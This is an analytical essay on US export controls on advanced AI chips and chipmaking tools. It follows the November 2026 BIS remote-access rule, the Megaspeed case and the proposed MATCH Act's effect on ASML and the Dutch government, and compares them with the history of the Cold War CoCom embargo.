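The midterm elections of 3 November gave the Democrats both chambers of Congress. The next day, the Dow Jones index of large American companies had its best day after a midterm since 1982. But voters had also backed limits on data centres, according to *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026), and on 5 November investors sold shares in the companies that make, house and power AI chips. The Nasdaq-100, which covers the largest companies on the exchange, fell 6.4 per cent and lost roughly $2.3 trillion in value. Nvidia fell 9.3 per cent and AMD 17.3 per cent.

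Officials were meanwhile arguing about limits on Nvidia's chip sales to China. Caputo and Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* on 11 November that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had again stalled the limits after a confrontation in the Oval Office. Their sources said Trump had approved action three times.

Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia the next day, and the S&P 500 began a seven-day losing streak. On Sunday 15 November BIS announced a rule on remote access to advanced chips, and on Monday it put the text on public display. The rule took effect when the Federal Register published it on Thursday 19 November, the day Trump and Xi held their talks in Shenzhen.

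On Friday 20 November the S&P 500 fell 3.7 per cent and the Nasdaq-100 fell 5.6 per cent, ending the Nasdaq-100's worst week since March 2020. NDTV Profit reported that an index of chipmakers fell 11 per cent. Nvidia fell 14 per cent after Reuters reported that US regulators were investigating its accounting. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the same day that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" and that remote access "has been curtailed", according to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

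Nvidia's board unanimously reinstated Huang on 23 November with Trump's backing, according to International Business Times UK's *'Potentially Telling': Tim Scott Threatens to Subpoena Lutnick*. Nvidia's shares soared that day. By Wednesday 25 November they were falling again, by as much as 9 per cent, and the Nasdaq was briefly in a bear market, at least 20 per cent below its recent high. The selling was at least as heavy in Asia. The Irish Times reported that South Korea's main index fell 6 per cent, SK Hynix 11 per cent and Samsung 10 per cent. Those two companies make up about half the index, so a long slump in memory chips would put more pressure on South Korea's government than on the US government.

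On the same day, Trump's government proposed its new tariffs on 14 economies. Falling shares had helped persuade Trump to pause tariffs in April 2025. This time he went ahead, although the tariffs were only proposals and would not take effect for months.

### What the rule requires

The rule is aimed at two ways in which Chinese companies get around the limits on buying chips: smuggling, and renting computing power abroad.

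The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) aims to curb smuggling by requiring a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Companies that are based in the United States or have an ultimate parent there are exempt if the exporter files certain reports. An American cloud company can therefore keep adding chips to a data centre in Malaysia while a Malaysian competitor waits for a licence. American companies will probably buy some of the chips that Nvidia would otherwise have sold to local ones, which reduces the rule's cost to Nvidia.

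To limit renting, the rule requires a licence for chips going to a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. According to Morrison Foerster, the threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of a chip's computing power. That is roughly 760 H200 chips at their published speed. Companies train leading models on many thousands of chips, so the threshold should cover most serious training.

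Operators can't avoid the limit by splitting the work between sites, because BIS adds together data centres that operate as one. The exporter also has to find out who owns the data centre's customers. If the operator can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes the exporter knew about the Chinese use, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. After that they face restrictions on future supplies.

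A large exception covers systems that recommend products or content, such as those of online shops and social media companies. Chinese internet companies can therefore keep renting foreign chips for part of their ordinary business. BIS also promises to consider other applications for data centres case by case, which is softer than a presumption of denial.

The rule also affects chip factories. A factory must presume that certain advanced chips need a licence unless it can show otherwise, and BIS has reduced the ways to show this when the chip's designer is neither on an approved list nor from a country BIS trusts. Holland & Knight expect immediate disruption for Israeli designers without approval. Taiwanese factories will have to apply this American test to their own customers.

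Washington is also pressing governments outside the supplier coalition to help. It threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, tougher licensing and a lower status in its export control system. When BIS considers a licence for one of the five countries, it will consider how effective that country's controls are and how well the country cooperates with American enforcement, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). A country like Malaysia could get easier access to chips by enforcing controls on them. But it would be cooperating partly under threat, and would have less reason to continue if Chinese or other suppliers could replace Nvidia.

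The most disputed part is BIS's claim that an October 2023 rule, which required a licence for chips "for an entity" with headquarters in China, always covered data centres where a Chinese company used more than half of the computing power. BIS advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out that the 2023 rule didn't expressly mention renting. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers from Congress. This history will help any company that challenges the rule in court.

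### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a Singapore company, bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. It provides computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, including some in Malaysia, a practice most of the industry believed was legal. US authorities have been investigating since 2024 whether it also smuggled chips into China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*. The case concerns both routes that the rule is meant to close, remote access and smuggling, in Southeast Asia, where four of the rule's five named countries are located.

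It also made the rule politically easier, because Huang, the best-known opponent of chip controls, lost much of his credibility in Congress in the week when officials were finishing the rule. The reports that led him to resign concerned, among other things, his relationship with the former Megaspeed executive whom US authorities suspect of spying for China. Beijing rejects that suspicion, and Huang says he does not share it.

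Bloomberg had reported that two Chinese firms installed Blackwell chips, which Nvidia is not allowed to sell to China, in a Shanghai data centre linked to the same executive. According to Singh, former OpenAI researcher Will DePue claimed that DeepSeek and three other Chinese companies had developed their latest models on Blackwells. Neither account proves that Megaspeed supplied the chips, and Chinese companies could have rented some abroad. But both made it harder to argue that the existing controls were working.

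Critics also blamed the Commerce Department, which had left Megaspeed off the Entity List. According to a summary of testimony from the House Foreign Affairs Committee, the department shared its proposed conditions for H200 sales with Nvidia in early 2026. Nvidia then collected suggested changes from Alibaba and ByteDance and passed their position on to US agencies. It is not clear whether Commerce adopted any of the changes. The summary says that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, also allowed Nvidia's lawyer to talk to enforcement officials about the Megaspeed investigation, and that they told the lawyer sharing details would be "highly unusual".

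### Treasury and Commerce

The Commerce Department normally writes export rules itself, but it shared credit for these limits with the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale reasonably takes this as a sign of the split within the administration. NDTV reports that the State Department also helped draft the limits. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the French bank Natixis, thinks officials in Beijing blame these divisions for the latest controls and so have a reason to stay close to Trump.

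The Commerce Department had been the more permissive side for some time. By May, it had approved nearly 900,000 chips for Chinese companies, including some that the Pentagon lists as linked to China's military. Lawmakers criticised Lutnick over the refusal to put dozens of Chinese companies on the Entity List, according to Reuters' *White House says Lutnick to testify about Nvidia exports before Senate committee*. Reuters had reported in November that a blacklisted Chinese university with close ties to the army bought H200s in October.

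The Treasury was only partly strict, however. Bessent's department wrote the rule, but one day after it took effect he said that sales of older Nvidia chips needed no further limits. The rule stops Chinese companies from renting the best chips but leaves sales of older ones alone. That suits someone who wants to satisfy Congress without ending the truce, whose extension Bessent negotiated.

The split also makes it hard to predict how strict the rule will be in practice. BIS, part of the Commerce Department, will decide licence applications case by case and judge which foreign governments tolerate evasion. Lutnick can add countries to the list of five after consulting the State Department or the national security adviser. The department that reportedly resisted the limits therefore controls much of their effect. If a slump strengthened Nvidia's case for relief, BIS could grant more licences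 without changing the rule, and outsiders might not find out for months.

### What the slump had to do with it

The fall in share prices almost certainly didn't cause the new rule. The rule is 132 pages long and appeared only 11 days after the sell-off of 5 November, and Trump had reportedly approved limits more than once before Huang resigned. But the fall didn't stop the rule either. BIS announced it on a Sunday and could have delayed its publication while markets fell from Monday to Wednesday. It could also have left the rule unenforced, as it did with the AI Diffusion Rule. The White House let the rule take effect even though Trump was meeting Xi that day.

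This counts against the idea that the US government loosens chip controls as soon as chipmakers' shares fall. It is much weaker evidence against the argument that a slump would eventually loosen them, because several events in November favoured stricter controls. The election result hurt AI shares by showing that voters disliked data centres, and it also gave control of Congress to a party that wanted stricter controls. The Nvidia scandal also drove down the shares and increased the pressure for new limits. The rule itself may have contributed to the week's losses. When the same events cause both a market fall and a new control, we can't treat the control as a response to the fall.

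Demand for chips had not collapsed either, and factories were not idle. In late November The Irish Times still described demand for memory chips for AI data centres as soaring. Derek Halpenny of MUFG, a Japanese bank, told the paper that Huang's return mattered little and that the real problem was higher interest rates, which made investors doubt the financing of the AI boom. On 20 November the US government was paying 4.93 per cent to borrow for ten years, even after the rate fell that day, and companies that borrow to build data centres have to pay more.

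If Halpenny is right that this was a financial slump, the fear of China should remain. But expensive borrowing may not reduce chip orders until months after shares fall, because companies finish the data centres they have already financed and cancel later ones. Richard Saperstein of Treasury Partners, an investment firm, told NDTV Profit that the market was already reacting to slower construction of data centres. If orders do fall later, any serious lobbying for Chinese sales to fill the gap would come in 2027, after the period in which the government looked firm.

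The Biden administration imposed the first broad limits on chip exports to China in October 2022, even though it was a bad year for chipmakers. Nvidia reported revenue 17 per cent lower in the quarter to October than a year earlier. This supports the view that fear of a rival can outweigh concern about a slump, but it was only a partial test. The weak demand was mostly for chips in personal computers and games consoles, and companies had not yet built their plans around sales of AI chips.

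Falling shares affected how Trump dealt with Nvidia's leadership in November. He pressed for Huang's return while the shares were dropping, and defended the decision by saying that "we have to protect people that come up with these unbelievable ideas", according to The Straits Times' *US to tighten controls if chips reached China*. This helped the company without giving it any new access to China. Trump may find it harder to help Nvidia without granting such access in a longer slump, when the company would need customers more than it needs a particular chief executive.

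### Blackwell chips and the passage of time

On 29 November, reporters asked Trump whether China should have Blackwell chips, and he answered, "No – not to Blackwell." He seemed as firm as Congress, but he has been more willing to sell less advanced chips, and which chips count as less advanced changes every time Nvidia releases a new generation.

Kevin Hassett, one of Trump's economic advisers, said on CNN that day that the government would tighten its procedures if it confirmed that the best chips had reached China. But he played down the harm, saying those chips would soon be outdated and newer ones would face closer scrutiny. By that reasoning, a Blackwell chip becomes an acceptable export once its successor is on sale. White House officials had justified the H200 sales in much the same way, saying they planned to keep Chinese buyers about 18 months behind.

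A slump could speed this up. If American customers postponed their orders, Nvidia might be left with unsold Blackwell chips just as the next generation arrived, and it could argue that they were old enough to export and too valuable to write off. The government could then approve the sales under its existing policy, without acknowledging that it had loosened controls. The AI OVERWATCH Act would prohibit such approvals for at least 18 months. Representative Michael McCaul, a Republican who favours strict controls, expects broad support for tightening them in the Congress that meets in January. That Congress will probably deal with the question while AI companies are still working out how many data centres they can afford.

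## Whether allies keep controls that cost them money

The market falls of 2025 and 2026 mostly tested the United States, which writes its own chip controls and can change them when it likes. Its allies the Netherlands and Japan, by contrast, give up sales of chipmaking tools largely at American request. Their broad controls on those tools date only from 2023, so their record is short. The Cold War provides a much longer record. Western states restricted sales to communist countries through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which lasted 44 years and outlived several recessions.

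### An embargo without a treaty

The United States and six West European states, including Britain, France and the Netherlands, set up CoCom at the end of 1949. By the time it closed, its 17 members were Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland. The members never signed a treaty. Their officials met privately in Paris and agreed on lists of weapons, nuclear goods and industrial goods with military uses.

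CoCom's members had to agree unanimously to add an item to a control list, remove one, or let a member make a one-off sale of a listed item. Each government then put the lists into its own law, licensed its own exporters and prosecuted its own offenders. CoCom had no inspectors and no power to punish anyone. The unanimity rule made controls hard to adopt and hard to drop. A government that regretted a control could either ask for an exception or ignore the list and put up with the other members' anger.

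American aid supported the arrangement at first. The United States gave Western Europe about $13 billion under the Marshall Plan between 1948 and 1952, followed by large amounts of military aid. The Mutual Defense Assistance Control Act of 1951, usually called the Battle Act, required the United States to end aid to any country that knowingly let strategic goods reach the Soviet bloc. For goods other than arms and nuclear materials, the president could make an exception if ending the aid would damage American security.

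Presidents made such exceptions repeatedly and never cut off an ally under the Act. The threat was hard to carry out because the United States was paying for Europe's defence in its own interest. But European governments couldn't be sure that Congress would stay so tolerant, and the Act let American negotiators blame Congress for their demands.

### The cuts of 1954 and Britain's break in 1957

CoCom's lists grew longest during the Korean War. Then Stalin died in March 1953, the fighting in Korea stopped in July, and West European governments had less to fear. They also had less American aid to lose, since the Marshall Plan was over. Britain was short of foreign currency, and its manufacturers wanted their old customers in Eastern Europe back. In February 1954, Prime Minister Winston Churchill called for much freer trade in goods without direct military use.

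President Eisenhower partly agreed. He thought a very broad embargo hurt the allies' economies and gained the United States little, although the Pentagon and many members of Congress wanted to keep it. The Americans, British and French worked out a compromise, and in August 1954 CoCom shortened its embargo list by about a third. Taken together with the lists of goods that members only limited or monitored, the reduction was nearly half. The allies gave up the controls that were hardest to justify on military grounds and kept the rest.

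The compromise left out China. Since the Korean War the allies had restricted about 200 more types of goods for China than for the Soviet Union, a gap known as the China differential. British ministers thought the differential pointless, because China could buy the same goods through Moscow. Britain also needed exports after the Suez crisis of late 1956 set off a run on the pound, and its colonies of Hong Kong and Malaya had traded heavily with China.

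Talks in Paris in May 1957 failed, and on 30 May Britain announced that it would drop the differential on its own. Most other members, including West Germany and Japan, soon did the same. The United States said it was disappointed but did not cut off aid. It kept its own near-total embargo on China until 1971, while the allies applied the Soviet list to both countries.

This was the clearest defection in CoCom's history, but it did surprisingly little damage. Britain broke one rule openly and explained why. Neither Britain nor the governments that followed it used the quarrel as an excuse to sell the weapons and advanced machinery still on the common list.

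### The Siberian pipeline

The worst dispute between the allies came during a recession. In 1981 and 1982, West European companies were signing contracts to build a pipeline of roughly 4,500 kilometres from Urengoy in Siberia to the Soviet border, and European utilities had agreed to buy the gas. Unemployment in Britain had passed three million. The contracts meant work for steel and engineering firms such as Mannesmann in West Germany, Creusot-Loire in France, Nuovo Pignone in Italy and John Brown in Scotland.

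The Reagan administration feared that the pipeline from Siberia to Western Europe would earn the Soviet Union hard currency and make Europe dependent on Soviet gas. After the Polish government declared martial law in December 1981, it banned American companies from supplying oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. European firms could still build the pipeline's compressors, partly because France's Alsthom made the crucial turbine rotors under licence from General Electric. So on 18 June 1982 Reagan extended the ban to American companies' foreign subsidiaries and to foreign firms using American licences, even for contracts already signed.

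The allies refused to comply. The French government requisitioned the local subsidiary of Dresser, a Texan company, to make it deliver its compressors. Britain used the Protection of Trading Interests Act of 1980 to forbid firms to obey the American order. Even Margaret Thatcher, Reagan's closest ally in Europe, objected. The United States barred several of the firms from receiving American goods or technology, but the deliveries went ahead. European leaders also pointed out that Reagan had lifted his predecessor's embargo on grain sales to the Soviet Union in 1981, so American farmers could sell to the Soviets while his order barred Scottish engineers from doing so.

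Reagan lifted the sanctions on 13 November 1982, after five months. He said the allies had agreed in return to study their energy trade with the Soviet Union, review export credits and strengthen CoCom's controls. France denied making a deal. The pipeline began carrying gas to Western Europe at the start of 1984.

A recession made the allies fight harder for these contracts, but they did not breach CoCom, because its members had never agreed to put the pipeline equipment on the list. They were defying a rule that Washington had imposed alone and applied to other countries' companies. During the same recession they kept their controls on computers and arms, and over the next few years they tightened several of them.

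### Toshiba and Kongsberg

The last major dispute concerned secret sales. Between 1982 and 1984 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba, shipped large computer-controlled milling machines to a shipyard in Leningrad. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the controllers. The machines could cut ship propellers very precisely, and the US Navy believed they helped make Soviet submarines quieter. Some experts noted, however, that the submarines had begun to get quieter before the sales.

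Toshiba Machine wanted a contract worth around $17 million and feared that a European competitor would take it. The company told Japan's trade ministry that the machines were a simpler type that CoCom allowed, and the ministry didn't check. An employee of a trading company involved in the deal reported it to CoCom at the end of 1985. The Japanese government at first found nothing wrong, and the affair became public only in the spring of 1987.

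Members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio in front of the Capitol. Toshiba's chairman and president resigned, and Japanese courts convicted two managers of the subsidiary. Japan raised its penalties and hired more licensing staff, and Norway also tightened its law. Norwegian police found that companies in other CoCom countries had made similar sales.

In 1988 Congress banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company for three years. It did little more to the two parent companies than ban them from selling to the US government. Lawmakers had wanted to exclude Toshiba from the American market altogether, but American computer makers that used its parts lobbied against that. The episode shows that a hidden sale can take a long time to come to light. Slow detection makes cheating more tempting in the game between suppliers, yet here the arrangement survived and enforcement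 improved.

### Why CoCom lasted and why it ended

Michael Mastanduno, an American political scientist, explains this record in *Economic Containment* (1992) by distinguishing two policies. Economic warfare is meant to weaken a rival's whole economy, whereas a strategic embargo withholds only goods that would directly strengthen its armed forces. Western Europe went along with something close to economic warfare for a few years around the Korean War. After that it would support only a strategic embargo, and the United States met resistance whenever it asked for more, as it did over the pipeline.

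Mastanduno also emphasizes American leadership. CoCom worked best when the United States kept its own controls strict, asked for few exceptions and could defend each item on the list. In the 1970s, as relations with Moscow improved, the United States did the opposite. American companies and officials asked for more exceptions than those of any other member, and the other members took the lists less seriously.

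The Swedish economist Gunnar Adler-Karlsson, however, argued in *Western Economic Warfare* (1968) that Europe had joined the embargo mainly under pressure from American aid. The historian Ian Jackson argued in *The Economic Cold War* (2001) that Britain did much to shape the embargo and pushed for the 1954 cuts to it, so American leadership explains less than it seems to.

Aid may well explain why the first lists were so long, but it can't explain why CoCom lasted, because economic aid to Western Europe had mostly ended by the mid-1950s and the core controls survived for nearly four more decades. Jackson's point is harder to dismiss. If resistance from Britain, the ally that objected most, produced a shorter list that all members could accept, then that resistance partly explains why CoCom lasted so long.

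CoCom closed on 31 March 1994 because the threat had changed. The Soviet Union no longer existed, Western governments wanted to help Russia reform, and a committee that gave each member a veto over sales to Moscow made little sense. The members had already cut the control lists deeply in 1990 and 1991. Europe had been in recession in 1993 and its exporters wanted the business, but exporters had wanted it in earlier recessions too, and CoCom had survived those. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced CoCom in 1996, gives no member a veto over another's sales.

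### The tool controls of 2023

The Dutch government restricted ASML's exports before it had a general rule on chipmaking tools. In 2019, after American lobbying, it let ASML's licence to export an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine to China lapse, and ASML has never shipped one there. The later controls concern deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, an older type. The best of these are immersion machines, which put a film of water between the lens and the wafer to print finer patterns. A factory can use them to make fairly advanced chips without EUV by exposing each wafer several times.

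On 8 March 2023 the Dutch trade minister told parliament that the government was preparing controls on advanced chipmaking equipment. The Dutch government's *Brief van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingssamenwerking* (2023), a letter sent the next month in response to a report that China had warned The Hague, describes the controls as national and country-neutral, so they do not name China. In another parliamentary paper, the Dutch government (2023) listed preventing unwanted strategic dependence and preserving Dutch technological leadership among the aims of its export controls. Japan also avoided naming China when it began requiring export licences for 23 types of equipment that July.

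Both governments can therefore present the controls as their own decisions. In September 2024 the Dutch extended their licensing to two older models of immersion lithography machines that the United States had already restricted under its own rules. Little changed for ASML, which now applied for export licences in The Hague instead of Washington. The change mattered to the Dutch government because it had replaced a US rule with its own.

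The same period gives some limited evidence of how allies would act in a slump. In October 2024 ASML cut its forecast for the following year because demand outside AI was recovering slowly, and its shares fell about 16 per cent in a day. China had become an unusually large customer. Although ASML was the country's most valuable company, the Dutch government loosened no controls and three months later announced more, this time on measuring and inspection equipment. But ASML could still sell China many of its DUV machines, so the existing controls took away only part of the market it most wanted.

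### What the MATCH Act would do

American toolmakers such as Applied Materials and Lam Research face stricter limits in China than their Dutch and Japanese competitors. When a Chinese factory can buy a similar machine elsewhere, the American companies lose business and the restriction achieves little. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act is meant to solve both problems by making allies adopt the American limits. Its sponsors make this argument in Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*.

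The US Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), introduced in April, would give the Commerce and State Departments 60 days to list the equipment and factories it covers. The equipment would include all immersion DUV machines and certain tools for etching and depositing material. For other tools, the test is whether China and other "countries of concern" can make enough comparable ones to meet 75 per cent of their own demand. The factories would include any run by Huawei, the chipmakers SMIC and Hua Hong, or the memory makers CXMT and YMTC.

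American diplomats would then ask allied suppliers to refuse licences for this equipment throughout China, and for almost anything going to the listed factories. If an ally hadn't done so by the deadline, Commerce would impose the limits itself. It could claim authority over any foreign machine with any American content, or cut off the supply of an essential American component. The second route would be particularly effective against ASML, whose light sources come from its subsidiary in California.

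The Act would also cover servicing. Lithography machines need regular repairs and adjustment, and Chinese factories already own many of them. Banning new sales would limit how fast those factories could expand, and banning servicing would also gradually reduce what they can make now. The Senate bill's definition of servicing includes remote diagnosis, software updates and training. The bill exempts existing foreign-owned factories in China from the countrywide limits, which would spare the memory plants of Samsung and SK Hynix.

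The House version began with the same 150-day deadline. In April, Representative Michael Baumgartner offered a replacement text in committee, the US House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), which gives allies more time but leaves officials less choice when that time runs out.

| | Senate bill | House substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to match American limits | 150 days | 240 days |
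| One possible extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
| When Washington would act alone | Officials certify that diplomacy has failed and that further delay would materially harm US security | Officials do not certify that all allied suppliers have matched the limits |
| Expiry | None | After five years |

If the president signed the Act on 31 December 2026, the Senate version would give allies until the end of May 2027, or the end of August with the extension. The House version would give them until the end of August or the end of October. Chinese factories could use those months to stockpile machines and parts, a risk that both texts mention.

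Both versions let Washington lift its limits once an ally adopts equivalent ones, and require it to restore those limits within 60 days of finding that the ally has materially weakened its own. This resembles the punishment in the game between suppliers, except that a statute would prescribe it. An ally tempted to quietly grant a few licences in a slump would know that Commerce had to respond if it found out. But the Battle Act also prescribed a penalty, and presidents found reasons not to apply it. The Senate bill leaves officials similar discretion, since they could decline to certify that delay would be harmful.

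The MATCH Act has advanced as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. In July the news report *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) said that senators would include it in an amendment to their version, along with the AI OVERWATCH Act and the Chip Security Act. American Compass, a conservative think tank, published a letter asking House leaders to keep all three in the final text. By 3 December congressional leaders had agreed to put three bills into the defence package. The MATCH Act appears to be one of them, since the leaders had folded the remote-access limits into the AI OVERWATCH Act.

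Congress had not yet passed the package. According to Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*, party leaders were considering combining it with a government funding bill, which would make it even harder to vote against. *ASML Aktie* (2026), from the German investor site Aktiencheck, expected a vote around mid-December.

### What ASML stands to lose

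Published figures for ASML's dependence on China differ because some count only sales of machines and others include servicing. Zacks' *ASML's Revenue Mix is Changing* gives China's share of machine sales as 33 per cent in 2025, down from 41 per cent in 2024. Zhang (2026), in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*, reports that China's share of all sales was 29.1 per cent in 2025. ASML's *Annual Report 2025* gives total sales of €32.7 billion, so China accounted for about €9.5 billion, of which machines would make up about €8.1 billion and servicing and upgrades the rest.

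ASML expects China's share of its sales to fall to about 20 per cent in 2026. Total sales should reach €44–45 billion, so sales to China would still be about €9 billion, almost unchanged. The share would fall because sales everywhere else would rise by more than half.

The Act might not eliminate all of this business. ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, estimates that it would cost the company 14 to 15 per cent of revenue and 16 to 17 per cent of operating income, according to *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) from IO+, a Dutch technology news site. The lost revenue would be roughly €6.5 billion on this year's sales. According to Aktiencheck's *ASML Aktie im Zangengriff der Politik*, an analyst at Bernstein puts 16 per cent of revenue at risk if China can buy no immersion machines, and JPMorgan expects a loss of about 10 per cent.

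At the moment, ASML might recover part of the loss. Its revenue rose 55 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, and it expects demand in 2027 and 2028 to exceed its planned production. A second Aktiencheck article, also headed *ASML Aktie*, says other customers might take the delivery slots that Chinese buyers gave up. They would replace the lost sales only to the extent that they want the same machines. AI chipmakers most want EUV machines, and ASML can't quickly turn an immersion machine into one.

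A slump would remove this cushion. If sales outside China halved while sales to China stayed at €9 billion, China would account for a third of ASML's revenue, and losing €6.5 billion in sales would cut the total by almost a quarter. The Dutch government would face this choice while suppliers and workers around ASML's headquarters in Veldhoven were already short of work. If Congress passes the Act in December, the deadline will be in 2027, when orders could drop following the market losses of November 2026.

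### The Dutch objections

The Dutch complaint is mostly about who decides. In June the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told reporters in Washington that "cooperation by force" would be undesirable (Sterling and Alper, *Dutch official presses US lawmakers over China chip export bill*). The two governments agree that China shouldn't get the tools it needs to make AI chips, but they disagree about selling and servicing some of the less advanced tools. The Act would ban all exports of immersion machines to China, exports that the Dutch now restrict only in part (van Gerven, 2026, *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls*).

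On the same trip, Sjoerdsma signed the Netherlands up to Pax Silica, an American-led group that coordinates AI supply chains and also includes Japan and South Korea. Opposing one American project evidently doesn't prevent a government from joining another.

The Dutch government sharpened its criticism in November, calling the Act's reach unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). A week later the foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said during a visit to Beijing that he was focused on making sure the Act did not pass. On 26 November Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that the Act might leave ASML unable to do any business in China (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*).

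He also accused Washington of a double standard for selling advanced AI chips to China while asking allies to withhold older tools. The Turkish news report *Hollandalı vekiller ASML'yi hedef alan ABD'nin MATCH yasa tasarısına itiraz etti* quotes him as suggesting that Washington put its own house in order first. European leaders made the same argument about grain in 1982. On Mastanduno's account, such a double standard is a serious problem for the coalition, because allies accept controls more readily when the leading country bears its share of the cost.

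The opposition in parliament goes well beyond the governing parties. Nine parties, from the Socialists to the right-wing JA21, signed a motion calling the Act unacceptable in its current form. Michiel Hoogeveen of JA21, who wrote the motion, admitted that the Dutch position was weak because the country depends heavily on the United States for security as well as trade. At the beginning of December parliament wrote to Congress, arguing that the Act could undermine the technological lead it was meant to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026).

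The Dutch have also involved the European Union. At a meeting of trade ministers on 30 November, the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that allies should agree on controls rather than impose them on each other. Mediafax's *O lege americană privind exporturile către China provoacă tensiuni cu UE* reports that ministers also raised their concerns with the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, who joined by video. Sjoerdsma discussed a joint response in case the Act passes but did not describe one. Prime Minister Rob Jetten planned to speak to Trump at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

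The Dutch government has not defected or offered to weaken the controls it adopted in 2023 and 2024. In written answers to parliament, it objected specifically to the Act's extraterritorial effect. But the public argument does harm even if the Act fails, because it gives Dutch voters a reason to see the existing controls as a favour to an ungrateful ally.

### How far CoCom is a guide

CoCom's members shared an obvious, nearby threat. Soviet divisions were stationed in East Germany, a few hundred kilometres from the Dutch border, and electronics sold to the Soviets might have ended up in tanks firing on Dutch soldiers. China threatens Taiwan directly and worries Japan, but most Dutch people have no comparable reason to fear its army. The Dutch accept that some tools are too dangerous to sell, but they are less willing to pay for a general effort to hold back Chinese chipmaking, which looks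 more like what Mastanduno calls economic warfare.

This distinction will be harder to draw for chips than it was for pipelines. An immersion machine can make chips for a car or, with more effort and waste, for an AI data centre. American officials can therefore reasonably argue that the older machines belong in a strategic embargo, and their argument will grow stronger if Huawei keeps increasing its output of AI chips with such machines. The allies' willingness to accept the controls may depend more on that evidence than on the state of the market.

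Allies now receive almost no compensation for keeping controls. The Marshall Plan helped to rebuild the economies whose trade the early embargo restricted. The Senate bill directs officials to assess "positive incentives" for allies but provides no money, and Washington is threatening several of the same governments with new tariffs. The AI boom now compensates ASML by filling its order book whether or not it can sell to China. Those orders would shrink in a recession, just when the allies needed them, whereas aid can continue through one.

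The United States has more power to coerce today than it had in 1982. Back then, the pipeline's builders could get rotors from a French factory, and European governments could order their companies to deliver. If the Dutch government ordered ASML to ignore American law today, the company would still need light sources from California. It could in theory move that work to Europe, but not within a 150-day deadline. The Netherlands extended its licensing in 2024, which suggests that this pressure can work, because a government may prefer its own control to an American one.

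Still, the American threat has limits, because every leading chipmaker depends on ASML's machines and engineers, including Intel and TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips. Severe American penalties on ASML would hurt American AI companies within months, much as a complete ban on Toshiba would have hurt American computer makers. Pressure can probably make ASML comply with a particular rule, but it is much less likely to keep the Dutch government cooperative for decades, including on machines that don't exist yet.

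CoCom needed 17 governments to police thousands of products, while neutral countries such as Sweden and Switzerland could sell some of the same products. Only ASML makes EUV lithography machines, and only ASML and the Japanese company Nikon make immersion lithography machines in quantity. With so few sellers, governments can spot a large sale more easily than CoCom could detect eight milling machines in Leningrad. But a small coalition is also more fragile, because the remaining members can't make up for one that leaves. Britain's break in 1957 opened part of the China trade but left the core of the embargo intact. If the Netherlands alone stopped controlling its tools, little of the lithography embargo would remain.

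Cold War cases suggest that a slump would first affect controls on goods whose danger the allies dispute. In 1982 European governments defended the pipeline contracts but kept their controls on military electronics. Dutch behaviour since 2023 fits this pattern, with strict limits on EUV machines and a dispute over older machines and servicing. The MATCH Act would move the disputed goods into the same category as the agreed ones, by American law if necessary. This might make the embargo more complete in good years, but in a recession it could turn the dispute over older machines into one about whether the Netherlands should follow American export policy at all.

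## Trade conflicts that strained security arrangements

CoCom's members quarrelled mostly about the embargo itself. But a trade conflict can also damage a security arrangement unrelated to the goods in dispute. For example, Japan could respond to an American tariff on its cars by relaxing its controls on chipmaking tools. Governments faced similar choices during economic trouble in the four cases below. Two of the security arrangements survived, one formed during the trouble, and one collapsed.

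### Japan and South Korea, 2019–23

In October 2018 South Korea's Supreme Court ordered the Japanese company Nippon Steel to compensate Koreans forced to work for it during the Second World War. Japan held that the two countries had settled such claims when they restored diplomatic relations in 1965. Japan called the ruling "unthinkable", according to Japan Today's *Japan to tighten export rules for high tech materials to South Korea*.

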